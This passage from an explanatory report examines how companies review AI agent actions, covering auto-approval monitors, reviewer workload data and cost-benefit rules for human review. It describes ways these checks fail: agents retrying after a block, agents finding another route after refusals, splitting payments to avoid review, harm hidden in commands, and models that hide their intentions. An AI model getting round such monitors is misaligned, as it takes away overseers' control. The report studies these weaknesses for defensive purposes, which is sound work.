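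A command can also cause harm that its text doesn't show. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which follows instructions stored in a project file. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Auto mode's check is based on the typed command and the user's messages, so the two cases can look identical. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 62.7% of tasks with harm hidden inside a tool still ended badly under auto mode. In a broader set of tasks, 14.8% ended badly under auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. These results are only a rough guide to the product, because they used models from two other companies, one for the agent and one for the check. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent.

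Limiting the number of blocks doesn't fully protect against a persistent agent. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding within three attempts. Repeated attempts at the same action are probably less independent than that, and the software instructs the agent not to work around a block.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when the tool works longer without interruption. The company also chose the commands for the experiment. As further evidence, it reports that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits. In the company's favour, it published the 17% miss rate, describes auto mode as no substitute for careful human review, and advises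 people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

When a coordinator hands a task to a worker in auto mode, the worker receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything the worker does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the coordinator delegates the task and again when the worker returns its result, though the second check can only attach a warning. In the refund system, a check at the handoff to the second worker could compare the summary with the customer's letter, but someone would have to instruct it to look for missing facts as well as unauthorised actions.

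OpenAI offers a similar check in Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The check approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agents found another way after four of the refusals, so only three cases reached a person. The check caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It does not examine actions inside the sandbox, so Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional monitoring for models that might hide their intentions.

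### When output outgrows review

Companies that keep human review can run short of reviewers if their agents' output grows faster than their staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target after ten months.

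Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Although the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell, their number rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 / 39 = 1.7), roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). Nearly all the additional pull requests were therefore either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person.

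The company found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code than to add a feature. The researchers caution that both measures miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The share of changes that developers undo would also stay low if nobody noticed the faults. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and can't show what would have happened if people had read everything.

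Code on GitHub shows a similar pattern, concentrated among a few accounts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor suitable weight. The review rate for the most heavily automated accounts fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

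He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how deeply, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read. Some developers already let AI make part of this choice. In the survey reported by *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% to choose between pull requests.

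### Deciding what still reaches a person

A request is worth a person's time when the expected loss that review prevents is larger than the cost of the review:

p × d × L > cost of the review

Reviewing a request is worth the cost when p × d × L exceeds the cost of the review, where p is the chance that the request is harmful, d is the reviewer's detection rate and L is the loss if a harmful request goes through. A two-minute review at $30 an hour costs $1. If 1% of requests are harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of them, review is worth the cost when the loss would exceed about $110. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the loss would have to exceed about $735. An alert takes four minutes to review but has an 8% chance of being real, so a reviewer who catches 90% of real problems is worth the cost when the loss would exceed about $27. This calculation leaves out the harm reviewers do when they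 wrongly reject a request.

The shop rarely knows p or L for a single request, so it needs simpler rules.

| Rule | What reaches a person | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Payments, deletions and replies to customers | Most of these are routine |
| Stakes | Refunds above a set amount | Small losses add up, and an agent can split a large payment |
| Uncertainty | Cases with a middling suspicion score | Confident mistakes never reach anyone |
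| Plans | One decision before the work begins | A plan doesn't show what each step will do |

Reviewing only irreversible actions saves little time, because nearly all of the 1,000 requests are payments. Limiting review to those that are also high-stakes saves much more. If one refund in ten exceeds $110, reviewers would read 100 requests a day, which would take a little over three hours. An automated check could handle the rest, with a limit on the total paid per order so that an agent can't avoid review by splitting a payment.

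*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) supports monitoring more closely where the stakes are higher. It compared models that decide which permissions an agent needs, and gave more weight to excess permissions that were more dangerous. Permission to read databases, which counted triple, made up 34% of the weighted excess. A company with similar results could remove up to a third of the measured risk by having a person review requests for that permission. Stricter models also disrupted more tasks. One removed a permission the agent needed in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for a more generous model.

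Uncertainty is useful as a supplementary rule for choosing which cases to review, but it works poorly as the main one, because the reviewer would see only cases in which the monitor had already detected something odd. The second worker was not uncertain about the double refund, because nothing in the summary suggested a problem.

Approving plans suits long tasks in which one decision can replace dozens of prompts. People also seem to read plans more critically than single requests. The shop would gain nothing, because each case has only one payment and reviewers would have as many plans to approve as payments. Approving a coding agent's plan to run `make clean` gives no protection if nobody knows what the command will do in that project.

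Better evidence can improve any of these rules. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and reports the effects to the model that decides whether to approve it. On the tasks with hidden harm, the model with this report blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of harmless ones with the same wording. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. The report added 0.2 cents to the cost of each task. The researchers tested their own design, and none of the test cases included an attacker who knew about it.

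The shop can't try out a real payment, but it can calculate the result in advance. An approval prompt could show "Order total: $80. Already returned by the bank: $40. This refund: $80." A reviewer could spot the double payment in seconds, as long as the software gets the $40 figure from the bank and not from the first worker's summary.

### What the shop loses with fewer prompts

Reviewers who read only alerts may get just as much practice at spotting harm, since they see nine harmful actions in 7 hours instead of ten in 33. But every case they read has already been flagged, so they no longer practise finding problems in cases that look ordinary. They also never see the kinds of harm that the monitor misses, which are the cases where the shop most needs a person.

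Fewer prompts also give the shop less data on how reviewers decide. When people answer 1,000 prompts a day, the shop can compare their decisions across months and types of request. In OpenAI's example, a person would get three prompts per 10,000 actions, so someone whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would get one every three or four days. If the shop added two seeded tests a day, about 87% of all prompts would be tests. Reviewers would soon expect every prompt to be a test, and the shop would learn little from the results about how they treat real requests.

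Neither problem justifies keeping all the prompts, because people who approve almost everything gain little practice from it. The shop can preserve some skill and data in less reviewer time. It could send reviewers 50 randomly chosen requests a day, even when the monitor found nothing, without telling them which requests these are. That would take 1.7 hours a day at two minutes per request. It could also add the monthly practice on old cases without the agents' summaries. If ten reviewers each did 50 cases at six minutes a case, the practice would take 50 hours in total.

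Together these exercises would take about 85 hours a month, assuming 21 working days. Going from 1,000 prompts to 109 alerts saves about 550 hours, so the exercises would use up roughly 15% of the saving. The random requests would also provide a baseline, which the alerts lack. If reviewers began to reject more of these requests, that would be an early sign that the monitor was missing something.
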